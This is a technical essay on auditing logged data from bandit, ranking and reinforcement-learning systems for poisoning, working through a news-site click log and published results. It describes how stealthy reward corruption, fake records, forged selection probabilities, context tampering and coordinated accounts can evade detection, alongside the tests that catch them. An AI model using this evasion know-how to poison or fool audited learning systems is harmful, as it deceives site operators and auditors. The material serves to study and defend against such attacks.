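Wang and colleagues call an attack stealthy if, on every site, their interval test detects it with probability at most δ, the same limit they prove for false alarms. Their Lemma 5 shows that a certain attack meets this definition, and Theorems 1 and 2 show when that attack succeeds.

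Against UCB1, the attack succeeds with high probability if r₁ is less than β(1) above the target's true average. If r₁ is higher than that, the earlier Lemma 3 shows that any undetected attack probably fails. Whether a stealthy attack is possible therefore depends on a single random reward. With ten arms, σ = 0.1, 10,000 rounds and r₁ half of β(1) above the target's average, Theorem 1 implies that UCB1 picks the target in at least about 9,700 rounds if the attacker chooses its settings well.

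The attack needs total corruption of order log T, but the amount rises steeply as r₁ approaches the limit. If Δ is the distance between r₁ and the limit, the leading term grows like σ²/Δ² for UCB1 and σ⁴/Δ⁴ for epsilon-greedy. Halving Δ can therefore require about four times as much corruption against UCB1 and sixteen times as much against epsilon-greedy.

The results for other learners are less clear. A stealthy attacker can steer the specially built learner mentioned earlier to any target on any site (Lemma 6). Lemma 7 describes another such learner, which meets a stricter condition that common algorithms like Thompson sampling also meet. The condition alone therefore gives no protection, though this doesn't prove that Thompson sampling is vulnerable, since the attack depends on how the special learner picks its arms. The earlier guarantee for learners with little randomness of their own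 (Theorem 3) starts only at 2β(1) above the target's average, so the range between β(1) and 2β(1) remains open, except for learners like UCB1 that have their own proof.

All of these results concern the interval test, the only one Wang and colleagues tried. To pass it, the attack of Lemma 5 keeps the recorded average of arm 1 on a fixed curve, so the arm's recorded rewards after the first contain no random noise. The test doesn't measure how much the rewards scatter, but anyone who plotted them would see a smooth line. In the simulations, the stealthy attack ran to the end without an alarm.

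The theorems also don't apply to clicks. The condition on r₁ always holds for clicks, because β(1) is 1.80, but an attacker can't make a record of zeros and ones follow a smooth curve. An attacker who wants to stay hidden in a click log is better off using a constant rule, which passes every test of the rewards.

### Attacks that start late or touch few records

Many attackers can't start at the first record. Their logs differ from clean ones, and we can calculate the minimum data any test would need to tell them apart.

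Suppose the auditor knows that an article's clean click rate is 6% and suspects that someone began erasing a quarter of the clicks on a certain date. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the corrupted log is from a clean one. It is the average, over corrupted logs, of the logarithm of

(probability of the log under the attack) / (probability of the log without it).

The learner's choice probabilities appear in both parts of the fraction and cancel. Only the article's displays after the attack began contribute, so

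KL = (expected number of those displays) × d(0.045, 0.06) ≈ 0.00217 × (expected number of those displays),

where d is the measure of misfit from the generalised likelihood ratio test. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use a standard inequality that limits what any test can achieve. With the two distributions exchanged, it reads

d(power, false alarm rate) ≤ KL.

If the KL divergence is zero, the power equals the false alarm rate, as in the proof for constant rules. For 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the left side is about 1.91, so the log must contain at least 880 affected displays on average. Even a test that is given both click rates and the date needs about 1,400, and the likelihood ratio test, which has to estimate all three, needs many thousands.

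A learner that starts showing the article less often may never collect that many. Rangi and colleagues prove that, for large enough t, a standard version of UCB chooses every arm at least log(t/2) times in t rounds, however the attacker changes the rewards. For ten arms and a million rounds, this guarantees only about 13 displays of each article.

#### A few falsified records among many

An attacker can also spread a small number of changes thinly over a long record. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, start from the fact that for the best possible test, the false alarm rate plus the probability of missing the attack equals

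1 − TV,

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If someone erases about 50 clicks at random from a million displays of the 6% article, the expected count falls from 60,000 to 59,950. The standard deviation of the count is about 237, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.92. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best test has a power of about 7.6%, even though it knows the clean click rate exactly.

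For long logs, Cai and Wu use a related measure, the squared Hellinger distance between the clean and corrupted distributions of a single record. If this distance shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of records n grows, every test fails in the limit, and if it shrinks more slowly, some test succeeds. For clicks, the threshold is roughly √n falsified records. An attacker who stays well below that number and spreads the changes at random evades any test of the click counts.

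Concentrated attacks are easier to find. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 daily click counts from many articles and converts each into a score, so that clean scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A small, unknown share of the days has a lower click rate because of an attack. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study this problem for n independent scores with a normal distribution. A fraction n^(−b) of the scores, with b between ½ and 1, shifts by √(2r·log n). Reliable detection is possible in the limit only if r is above a boundary that they credit to Ingster:

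- b − ½, if b is at most ¾,
- (1 − √(1 − b))², if b is larger.

Below the boundary, even a test given the exact size and share of the shifts fails. The next table applies the formula to 10,000 scores. The last column is for a simpler test that uses only the most extreme score.

| Affected days out of 10,000 | Smallest detectable shift, best test | Most extreme score only |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.35 standard deviations | 1.58 |
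| 10 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

If an article gets 1,000 displays a day and has a 6% click rate, erasing a quarter of its clicks shifts the day's score by about two standard deviations. Under the formula, the boundary for that shift is about 14 affected days. These figures are only a guide, because the theory describes the limit of large n and the auditor would need to know the clean click rate for every article and day.

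The auditor doesn't need to know the size or share of the shifts. Donoho and Jin analyse a statistic called higher criticism, which John Tukey introduced with a story about a psychologist who was proud of 11 significant results at the 5% level. The psychologist had run 250 tests, so chance alone would have produced 12.5. Higher criticism compares the number of significant scores with the number expected by chance, not just at 5% but at every level up to some maximum:

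√n · (fraction significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

The statistic is the largest of these values, and it detects an attack anywhere above the boundary. The best evidence often lies well beyond the typical attacked score. When r is below ¼, the best evidence is at twice the shift, where attacked scores are rare but clean ones are much rarer.

Daily click counts are only roughly normally distributed. *Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2015) reports that Arias-Castro and Wang found similar behaviour for Poisson distributions, which often fit counts of rare events well.

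### Two results from reinforcement learning

Attackers can also evade detection in reinforcement learning, where a system takes a series of actions and each one affects the situation it faces next. Franzmeyer and colleagues study an attacker who changes what the system observes. They define an ε-illusory attack as the most harmful attack whose KL divergence from normal observations is at most ε. A perfect illusory attack has a divergence of zero.

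Their smallest example has two starting states, with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔, and the victim must choose the right action for the state it sees. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the victim's expected reward from 1 to 0, but also swaps how often the victim sees each state. In the perfect attack, the attacker shows the wrong state every time the true state is the first and half the time it is the second. The victim then sees the first state with probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, as before, and its expected reward is ⅙.

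The perfect illusory attack is harder to detect than the constant rule on the news site. Erasing a quarter of the clicks produces the log of a different clean site, so an auditor who knows the true click rate can detect it. The perfect illusory attack reproduces the observations of the environment the victim trained in. This is possible because Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim receives no separate reward signal while under attack. A news site could face something similar if an attacker moved clicks from phone users to desktop users. The article's overall click rate would stay at 6%, but a learner that uses device type would draw the wrong conclusions.

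Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested the idea on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A detector with a false alarm rate of 3% caught earlier attacks nearly every time and ε-illusory attacks very rarely. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks spotted the earlier attacks easily, but had no clear success with the ε-illusory ones. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate ability to detect them.

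A second result is more encouraging for the defender. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) consider an attacker who first watches a system to learn how it behaves, then feeds its controller false readings. The controller has learned to predict the long-term reward of each action in each state. Their detector compares each prediction with the reward that follows plus the predicted value of the next state, then averages the differences for each state and action.

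Let ε̄ be an upper limit on the error in the controller's predictions, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to future rewards. In a clean system, the average difference settles at or below (1 + γ)·ε̄. Under attack, it settles at or above Φ − (1 + γ)·ε̄, where Φ is the smallest discrepancy that the attacker's imperfect model causes in any state and action. The detector can guarantee both detection and no false alarms, with high probability in a long enough record, if

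Φ > 2·(1 + γ)·ε̄.

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition. The defender must know the system better than the attacker does. If the attacker is active only a fraction ν of the time, ν·Φ replaces Φ.

In a simple bandit, γ is zero because choosing an article has no effect on later visitors. The condition then requires the shift in an article's click rate to be more than twice the auditor's error. To detect a fall from 6% to 4.5%, the auditor must know the clean rate to within 0.75 percentage points, which takes about 3,900 trusted displays at 95% confidence. If the attacker erases clicks only a third as often, the auditor needs about 35,000 displays.

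Rani and Franceschetti prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient, but only for their detector. It also has to hold whichever states and actions the controller visits, so Φ is the discrepancy at the least revealing state-action pair. Even when the condition fails, a controller that visits other pairs may detect the attack, and so may a different test.

They also show that the defender's learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's. Their detector achieves this proportional growth, with a factor of order (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 400 times as large at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.4. In a simulated random walk with γ = 0.4 and 1,000 trials per setting, a straight line separated the learning times at which the detector usually succeeded from those at which it usually failed.

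### Verified rewards for a learner

A verified reward is a true reward value received through a channel that the attacker can't alter. The proof for constant rules doesn't apply when verified rewards are available, because they add information that isn't in the log. Rangi and colleagues study how many verified rewards a learner needs to keep its regret at order log T when there is no limit on the attacker's total change to the rewards. The learner can request verification in any round, but only for the arm it has chosen.

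The answer is of order log T. If the number of checks grows more slowly, like a power of log T below one, some attack can push the regret above order log T. A simple method shows that order log T is also enough. The learner first experiments until it is confident which arm is best, verifies every reward in that phase, and then sticks with the winner. False rewards in the second phase do no harm because the learner ignores them. The expected number of checks is at most of order

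Σ log T / gap²,

where the sum runs over all arms except the best and each gap is the difference from the best arm's average. This method has a small chance of experimenting until the log ends, so Rangi and colleagues also give a version of UCB that mixes checks into normal operation and needs a number of the same order.

The number of checks can be large even when it is of order log T. On the news site, the gap between the best article and the target is 0.01, so for a million visits the target's term alone is about 138,000, ignoring constants.

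The learner also can't fix the number of checks in advance. Rangi and colleagues prove that, for any budget of B checks, an unlimited attacker can cause regret of order T·√(K/B) on some sites. On those sites the best arm is only slightly better than the others, and B checks are too few to identify it. If the attacker's total change is also limited to C, and the attacker must act before seeing which arm the learner chose, another of their algorithms keeps regret to about the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring the number of arms and logarithmic factors. They leave open whether an efficient method exists against an attacker who sees the choice first and whose budget is unknown.

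### Verified rewards for an auditor

An auditor has an easier job than the learner, because detecting an attack doesn't require finding the best article. On the news site, the best article has a 6% click rate and the attacker erases a quarter of its clicks, which falsifies 0.25 × 6% = 1.5% of its records. The auditor compares the recorded reward with the true one for a random sample of that article's displays. The chance that n checks all miss the false records is 0.985ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 199, so 199 checks are enough to find a mismatch with 95% probability.

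The auditor could instead collect a separate clean sample from other visitors and compare the two click rates. With a two-sided test at a 5% false alarm rate, this takes about 3,500 records in each group for a power of only 80%. The difference grows as the attack gets smaller:

| Recorded click rate (true rate 6%) | Falsified records | Checks for a 95% chance of a mismatch | Records per group to compare rates, 80% power |
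|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1.5% | 199 | 3,500 |
| 5% | 1% | 299 | 8,200 |
| 5.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 880,000 |

Checking records against their true values takes far fewer records than comparing two groups, because it removes the randomness of clicks. In a group comparison, most of the difference between individual records comes from whether readers happened to click, whereas every checked record in a clean log matches its true value. The number of checks needed therefore grows like 1/(share of false records), and the number of records needed for a comparison grows like the square of that.

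The number of checks needed depends heavily on where the auditor samples. If the attacked article has 10,000 of the site's million displays, its 150 erased clicks are 0.015% of the whole log, and a random sample of the log would need nearly 20,000 checks. Checking 199 displays of each of the ten articles takes 1,990. Similarly, if the attack was confined to a period containing a tenth of the article's displays, the auditor would need 1,996 checks spread over the article's whole record, but 199 within that period.

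The number of checks needed also depends on whether the attacker adds clicks or erases them. Suppose an attacker adds false clicks that raise the target's rate from 5% to 7%. Only 2% of the target's displays are false, but they account for two of every seven recorded clicks, so checking nine clicks gives a 95% chance of finding one. Erased clicks are harder to find because they are mixed in with the far more numerous genuine non-clicks, and checking only non-clicks reduces the number of checks just from 199 to 190. Fake records are often easy to find if the auditor can confirm whether a visit took place. In the earlier example, where an outsider added 201 false non-clicks to 1,000 genuine displays, 17 checks would give the same 95% chance.

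A single mismatch proves that the record is wrong, provided the verified value is right. If the two sources disagree in 0.2% of clean records because of lost signals or mismatched times, 199 checks will produce at least one mismatch about a third of the time. To allow for this, the auditor can make about 370 checks and raise an alarm only at three or more mismatches. This keeps the false alarm rate below 5% and the power at about 95%, but it requires a good estimate of the normal error rate. The auditor must also keep the attacker from knowing in advance which records will be checked, because the attacker could avoid corrupting those.

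Verification compares the log with what visitors did, regardless of why they did it. If a bot opens the page and never clicks, its record is accurate, so it will pass all of these checks.

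## Checks that use selection probabilities, contexts and ranking positions

A bot that visits the site leaves an accurate record, but someone who invents a record must make it agree with everything else the site stored about the same visit, such as which article appeared, how likely the learner was to choose it, and its position on the page.

### Matching rewards to displays

The simplest check, called reconciliation, needs no statistics. Many sites add a row to a serving log whenever they display an article, and the reward arrives later with an identifier that links it to that row. The auditor can check that every reward matches exactly one display of the same article.

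Reconciliation is well suited to detecting the fake-record injection that Zeng and colleagues study, because a reward for an article that the site never displayed has no matching row. Checking the reward values alone would miss the injection, since the false rewards are all valid values. In the earlier example, where an outsider added 201 false non-clicks to 1,000 genuine displays, reconciliation would leave all 201 unmatched.

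The check works only if users must be shown an item before they can give feedback on it. A restaurant app may accept reviews from people who found the restaurant on their own, so an unmatched review can be honest. Software faults also leave records unmatched by losing identifiers, but they should affect all articles about equally, while an attacker's unmatched records will concentrate on a few.

A bot passes reconciliation because the site really displayed the article to it. However, the bot can't choose which articles it sees. If the learner shows the best article on a tenth of visits, the bot needs about 2,010 visits to collect 201 non-clicks on it. Reconciliation therefore makes this attack about ten times as laborious but doesn't detect it. Reconciliation does nothing against an insider who erases clicks, because the displays are genuine, or one who can write to both logs.

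### Counting choices against their probabilities

If the site has no separate serving log, selection probabilities can do part of the same job. Take one arm, and let p_t be the logged probability that the learner chooses it in round t. Let A_t be 1 if the learner does choose it and 0 otherwise. Given everything that happened before the choice, A_t has an average of p_t, so A_t − p_t has an average of zero. The running total

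S_n = (A₁ − p₁) + (A₂ − p₂) + … + (A_n − p_n)

is therefore a martingale, like the auditor's wealth in a fair bet. The learning rule affects S_n only through the probabilities, which the log already contains, so the auditor doesn't need to know the rule. If the probabilities are fixed, the variance of S_n is the sum of p_t·(1 − p_t). If the learner adjusts them as it goes, that sum still serves as an estimate of the variance.

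Suppose a log has 100,000 records, and the learner chose a certain article with probability 0.01 each time. The article should appear about 1,000 times. An attacker now adds 200 false records of it, each with the usual probability of 0.01. The log has 100,200 records, so the expected count is 1,002, but the actual count is about 1,200. The standard deviation is

√(100,200 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31.5,

so the excess of 198 is about 6.3 standard deviations.

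Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, call this comparison the arithmetic mean test. They suggest judging the gap with a concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's. Freedman's inequality is a better choice here because it uses the actual variance, which gives a probability below one in 50 million for a gap this large. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance and gives a bound of only 91%. The auditor can also bet, multiplying an imaginary stake by 1.2 whenever the learner chooses the article and by 0.988/0.99 whenever it doesn't. With the false records, a stake of one unit grows to about 120 million, and this result is valid whenever the auditor stops.

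Drift in the rewards can't cause a false alarm in this check, because the learner still chooses an article with the logged probability even if readers lose interest in it. But the check also can't detect reward perturbation. If an insider erases clicks, the learner lowers the article's probability and then chooses it at that lower rate, so its choices still match the log.

The learner must also choose at random. UCB1 always picks the article with the highest score, so the selection probability in every row is 1 and A_t − p_t is zero.

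An attacker can hide false records of one article by adding false records of others. For 1,200 appearances to look normal at a probability of 0.01, the log must contain 120,000 records, so the attacker would have to add another 19,800 false records of other articles. Someone who can write to the log freely could do this, but would need 20,000 false records instead of 200.

### Checks on importance weights

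Li and colleagues describe a second check, the harmonic mean test. The auditor scores each record 1/p_t if the learner chose the article and 1/(1 − p_t) if it didn't. Each case contributes 1 to the expected score, so the average should be close to 2. In the example, the false records raise the average to about 2.20, which is again 6.3 standard deviations above the expected value.

The two tests differ when the probabilities vary. Suppose the learner chose an article with probability ½ in the first 50,000 rounds and 0.001 in the next 50,000, and the attacker adds 40 false records to the second period. In the overall count, 40 extra records are about 0.4 standard deviations, because the first period contributes most of the random variation. In the harmonic test, each false record scores 1,000, and the excess is about 5.7 standard deviations. An auditor who applied the count test to the second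 period alone would detect the excess equally well.

Li and colleagues ran both tests on about 15 million page views from a search engine that was testing corrections for misspelt queries. The tests found no major problem in the final data, though they had helped to find faults in earlier versions of the collection process. These faults were not attacks, and the researchers warn that the tests detect only some data problems.

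Both tests need a fixed set of arms. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) uses a more general check because its data come from the advertising company Criteo, whose banners show one to six products from a pool that changes with the visitor. For any other rule for choosing banners, let π be the probability that it would have made the logged choice. The ratio π/p is an importance weight. Since the system makes each choice with probability p, the expected weight is the sum of p × π/p over all choices, which is the sum of π, or 1, provided the system gives every possible choice some chance.

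For a rule that always picks the article in the first example, the weight is 100 when the learner picked that article and 0 otherwise. The 200 false records raise the average weight from 1 to about 1.20. This version needs only the probability of the chosen article, which is the only probability many logs record.

Lefortier and colleagues ran the check on over 103 million ad displays. For a rule that picks products uniformly at random, the average weight was 0.982 ± 0.012 with one product per banner and 0.931 ± 0.048 with two. Both 99% intervals exclude the expected value of 1, although nobody suspected tampering. A few very unlikely banners with very large weights cause this. The largest value of 1/p was about 540,000 with one product and over two quadrillion with six. Most samples contain too few of these banners, so the average tends to be low and the usual confidence intervals are too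 narrow. An average slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence that someone deleted records.

The auditor can compare the log with a rule closer to the site's own. When the alternative rule followed Criteo's system 63 times out of 64 and chose at random otherwise, the average weight for one product was 1.000. But using a closer rule makes the check less sensitive. If the auditor uses the system's own rule, every weight is exactly 1, whatever false records the log contains.

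### If the attacker can forge the probabilities

All these checks depend on the attacker being unable to choose the probabilities. If the attacker writes a probability of 1 on each of the 200 false records, each record adds 1 to both the count and the expected count, so the gap between them disappears. The harmonic average also barely moves. Probabilities of 1 would stand out among rows with 0.01, but an insider who can rewrite the whole column could raise the article's probability to 0.012 everywhere and lower the other articles' probabilities to compensate.

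Estimated probabilities have the same weakness. An auditor who estimates the article's probability from its share of the log gets 1,200/100,200, so the expected count is 1,200 and the check always passes. Common statistical models of which arm is chosen also match each arm's total count exactly if they include a separate constant for each arm.

Li and colleagues describe a stronger safeguard, which they credit to Léon Bottou and others. With every choice, the site logs the random number generator's seed and the probabilities of all the arms. The auditor can then repeat the draw and check that it gives the same arm. This requires the sampling code but not the learning rule. The attacker must not be able to choose the seed, since finding one that selects an arm with a probability of 0.01 takes only about 100 tries. The site could prevent this by calculating each seed from the visit's identifier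 and a secret key.

### Comparing rewards with what the context predicts

The auditor can use contexts to look for corruption that cancels out in an article's overall average, as in the earlier example of moving clicks between phone and desktop users. Suppose the click rate is 4% on phones and 8% on desktops, with equal traffic from both, and an attacker swaps the two rates. In 1,000 phone visits, the log then contains about 80 clicks instead of 40, which is about 6.5 standard deviations more than expected.

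The general method is to test residuals, where a residual is the recorded reward minus the reward a model predicts for that article and context. If the model is right and the log is clean, each residual has mean zero given everything before the click, so the running total is again a martingale under any learning rule. The auditor can total the residuals separately for phones, evenings or new readers.

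A wrong model of click rates will cause false alarms. Suppose an article's true click rates are 4% for phones in the morning, 8% for phones in the evening and 6% for desktops at both times. An auditor's model adds one effect for the device and one for the time of day. With equal traffic in all four groups, its best fit predicts 5% for phones in the morning. After 10,000 such visits, the model predicts 500 clicks and the log has about 400, a gap of 4.6 standard deviations even though nobody poisoned the log. More data makes this worse, because the gap grows faster than the random variation. A model with a separate rate for each group avoids this error but has fewer visits for each estimate.

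The predictions also have to come from somewhere. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), each recorded reward is the sum of three parts:

θ·x + noise + corruption,

where x is a list of numbers describing the choice and θ is a list of unknown weights. If the corruption itself has the form δ·x, the rewards fit a linear model with weights θ + δ perfectly. One attack in the paper's experiments reverses the sign of θ, so the best choices look worst and the linear model still fits. An auditor who estimates θ from the corrupted log sees nothing wrong until the attacker's budget runs out and the rewards change back. An auditor with weights from trusted data would notice at once.

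Averages over whole articles can also miss a narrowly aimed attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) shows how an attacker can slightly alter stored rewards so that the learner picks the attacker's chosen arm in one chosen context. On the news site, an attacker could promote an article only to phone users in the evening.

An attacker can also falsify the context instead of the reward. The attack in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) alters contexts before the learner chooses, without access to the rewards. It keeps the altered contexts close to normal ones and the changes smooth over time. The selection probabilities will pass their checks, because the learner calculated them from the false context. The reader's click still depends on the true context, so residuals may reveal the mismatch.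 A second record of the context from another source would also reveal it.

### How geometry limits an attack

Contexts can make some attacks impossible with only small changes to the data. However, *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that an attacker can make any contextual bandit algorithm almost always choose a target arm while changing the rewards by a total that is a vanishing share of the log. In that setting each arm has its own weights, so lowering one arm's rewards doesn't affect the learner's estimates for another.

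Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, study arms that share one set of weights θ. Their example has three arms:

| Arm | Features | True average reward with θ = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 |

If the learner nearly always chooses the target and the attacker changes little in total, the target's rewards must be almost entirely genuine. The learner will therefore correctly estimate the second weight as 1. Call its estimate of the first weight α. The predicted rewards of arms 2 and 3 are then 2 + α and 2 − α, so at least one is 2 or more, which is higher than the target's 1. LinUCB, a standard learner that adds an exploration bonus to the linear prediction, therefore can't settle on the target. Without arm 3, the attacker could use the false weights (−2, 1), which reduce arm 2's reward to zero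 and leave the target's at 1.

Their theorem turns this into a general test, which searches for false weights, within a size limit, that keep the target arm's average reward unchanged and put every other arm's at least ε below it. If the largest possible ε is positive, an attacker can steer any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T. If not, the proof shows that at least one such learner, LinUCB, resists every attack that makes only small total changes to the rewards. An auditor who doesn't know the learning rule can't assume this resistance, because the attack can still succeed against a learner that ignores the features.

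But the auditor can also use the geometry to check the data without knowing θ or the learning rule. In the example, the features of arms 2 and 3 add up to four times those of the target, so their average rewards must add up to four times the target's. The true values satisfy this relation, since 3 + 1 = 4 × 1. An attacker who lowers both rivals below 1 to fool a simpler learner breaks it.

When an attack is possible, the attacker can make the false rewards follow the false weights exactly, apart from added artificial noise, so all the relations between arms still hold. To do this from the start, the attacker must know θ. Wang, Xu and Wang also give an attack that does not require knowing θ. It first gathers rewards on the target to judge whether the attack is feasible. If the rewards follow different rules before and after that judgment, a residual test could detect the change.

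### Clicks in a ranked list

In a ranked list, whether someone clicks on an article also depends on its position. A click model describes how. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, study the two most common ones:

- In the **position-based model**, the reader looks at position k with a fixed probability κ_k and then clicks with a probability μ that depends only on the article. The click rate is κ_k·μ.
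- In the **cascade model**, the reader goes down the list from the top, clicks on the first article that appeals and stops. There is at most one click per list.

Under the position-based model, moving an article from the top to the second position should multiply its click rate by the same factor for every article. If that factor is one half, an article with a 6% click rate at the top should get 3% in second place. If an attacker adds clicks only when the article is second and raises its rate there to 4%, then 5,000 displays show about 200 clicks instead of 150, a gap of 4.1 standard deviations if the auditor knows the expected rate. An attacker who erases the same share of an article's clicks at every position leaves the ratio unchanged, so the article just looks less appealing.

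A check based on the cascade model is harder to evade. Suppose articles A and B each appeal to 10% of readers, and A stands above B in 1,000 lists. About 100 readers click on A and stop. Of the other 900, about 90 click on B. If an attacker erases every click on A, the log shows 1,000 readers who passed over A, only 9% of whom clicked on B. When B is at the top, its rate is 10%. In a clean log, B's click rate among readers who reach it shouldn't depend on what is above it, so this difference is evidence of tampering even if the attack has followed one constant rule since the first display. Detecting it with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate takes about 13,500 lists with A above B and another 13,500 with B at the top. The attacker could remove the difference by moving a tenth of the clicks on A to B and deleting the rest, but would need to know how popular B is.

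A wrong click model causes false alarms, just as a wrong reward model does. For example, the cascade model allows at most one click per list, but some readers open several articles in separate tabs. The auditor needs trusted traffic to measure how often this happens.

Some attacks are designed to fit these patterns. Zuo and colleagues adapt reward attacks to clicks by aiming for an older, more cautious estimate of the target's click rate whenever the attack cannot reach the current one, so the falsified feedback is always a valid 0 or 1. Their attack on a position-based learner leaves clicks unchanged for the target and just enough randomly chosen other articles to fill the list, and erases clicks on the rest. The auditor would see one fixed group of articles keep getting clicks while all the others lose theirs.

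*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes the list instead of the clicks. Malware in the reader's browser could do this by replacing the target item's rivals with unattractive items that the attacker uploaded beforehand. The reader responds honestly to the altered list, but the site records the clicks as responses to the original list. The clicks follow the click model exactly, so no test of the model can detect the attack. The site could detect it if a trustworthy part of the page reported which items appeared.

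Their other attack, attack-then-quit, is far less subtle. For a limited period, the attacker records a click on the target whenever it is in the list and records no other clicks, then stops. The target's click rate is 100% in every position during that period and drops to its true level afterwards. The attack works on two learners that discard or demote items on early evidence, so the genuine clicks that follow come too late to undo the effect.

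### Poisoned estimates of other rules

A site can also use selection probabilities to estimate how many clicks it would have received under a different selection rule, which is called off-policy evaluation. The basic estimate is the average of reward × π/p, where p is the probability with which the site chose the logged item and π is the probability that the other rule would have chosen it. An auditor might use this to estimate how many clicks the site lost to an attack.

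When weights are large, a few false records can distort this estimate. In the earlier example, suppose the article with probability 0.01 has a true click rate of 5%, so its 1,000 displays produce 50 clicks. The estimate for a rule that always shows it is 50 × 100/100,000, or 5%. If the attacker's 200 false records are all clicks, the estimate rises to 250 × 100/100,200, or about 25%, although only 0.2% of the log is false. Dividing by the average weight reduces it to 21%, which is still about four times the true rate. The auditor would see a warning sign in the average weight of 1.20, provided the attacker hasn't forged the probabilities.

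Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, study an attacker who knows the data, the rule being evaluated and the estimation method. The attacker calculates how much a small change to each record would shift the estimate, then alters the most influential records within a size limit. In a simulated HIV treatment task, changing 3% to 5% of the observed patient states produced an error of more than 340% in the estimated value of the best treatment rule. In a simulated driving task called MountainCar, the error was 100%.

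Of the five estimation methods compared, the two most robust both divide by the total of the importance weights. A third method also does this but relies on a fitted model of future rewards, and it was among the least robust. These tasks involve sequences of decisions, in which errors can accumulate from step to step, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a news site.

The attack can also work through the selection probabilities. Lobo and colleagues estimate these from the same data, so altering the states changes the estimated probabilities and therefore the weights. A site can prevent this by logging the true probabilities when it makes each choice.

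### Anomaly detectors on stored data

An auditor could also run a general anomaly detector, which scores each record by how unusual it looks. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested one called GradCon on stored data from three simulated robots. Their poisoning attack slightly alters rare patterns of behaviour in the data so that they become common ones. Changing 1% of the data reduced the trained systems' performance by 83% on average.

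For the detection test, they poisoned 5% of the data. GradCon's average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of targets found, was 12.5% on the poisoned data and 12.0% on the clean data. It had scored over 87% on other kinds of data. The poisoned and clean scores barely differ, but both are so low that the result doesn't prove the attack is hard to detect. The attack also makes unusual records look more ordinary, which is presumably the worst case for a method that looks for unusual records. Counting the rare patterns and comparing the total with an earlier data set might work better.

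Claims that an attack is stealthy need to be tested. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) state in the abstract of *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that their attack evades leading statistical and spectral defences, but their experiments measure only the damage to the trained systems.

A detector that scores records one at a time would have even less information to use in a click log, because a false click on article 7 by a phone user in the evening can have exactly the same entries as a genuine one.

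## Finding accounts that act together

An attacker usually needs many false clicks. If the log contains account identifiers, the auditor can group the records by account to find where those clicks came from. Suppose the news site displays the target article 100,000 times, and ten accounts under the attacker's control each see it ten times and click every time. The article gets about 5,095 clicks instead of 5,000, an excess of only 1.4 standard deviations. But a reader with a 5% chance of clicking would click ten times out of ten only about once in ten trillion cases, so each of the ten accounts stands out.

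That calculation treats all readers as alike. A keen reader who clicks half the time has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of clicking ten times out of ten, and a large site has many keen readers. The auditor therefore needs to know how much genuine accounts differ.

### Testing one account at a time

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a per-account test for a website that ranks AI chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. In bandit terms, each pair of chatbots is an arm and the vote is the reward. The site chooses pairs adaptively, favouring those where one more vote would most reduce uncertainty.

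The test compares each of an account's votes with earlier votes on the same pair. A vote counts as 1 if the visitor prefers the second chatbot in the pair and 0 if the visitor prefers the first. The p-value of a new vote is

p = (1 + number of past votes at least as high) / (1 + number of past votes).

If 59 of 199 past voters preferred the second chatbot, a new vote for it has a p-value of 60/200, or 0.3. Chiang and colleagues prove that this p-value is valid if the new vote and the past votes are exchangeable. The votes are only approximately exchangeable because the site uses past votes to decide which pairs to show. The permutation test failed on dropped arms for the same reason.

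Fisher's method then combines the account's first j p-values into one score:

M = −2·(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_j).

If the p-values were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, M would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. The test checks M at five points in the account's first 100 votes and flags the account if M is in the top α/5 of that distribution at any of them. The points are chosen at random so that an attacker can't prepare for the checks.

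The table shows how long an account can keep voting for the second chatbot before its score is high enough, for α = 0.1.

| Share of past voters who voted the same way | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 112 |
| 37% or more | no number is enough |

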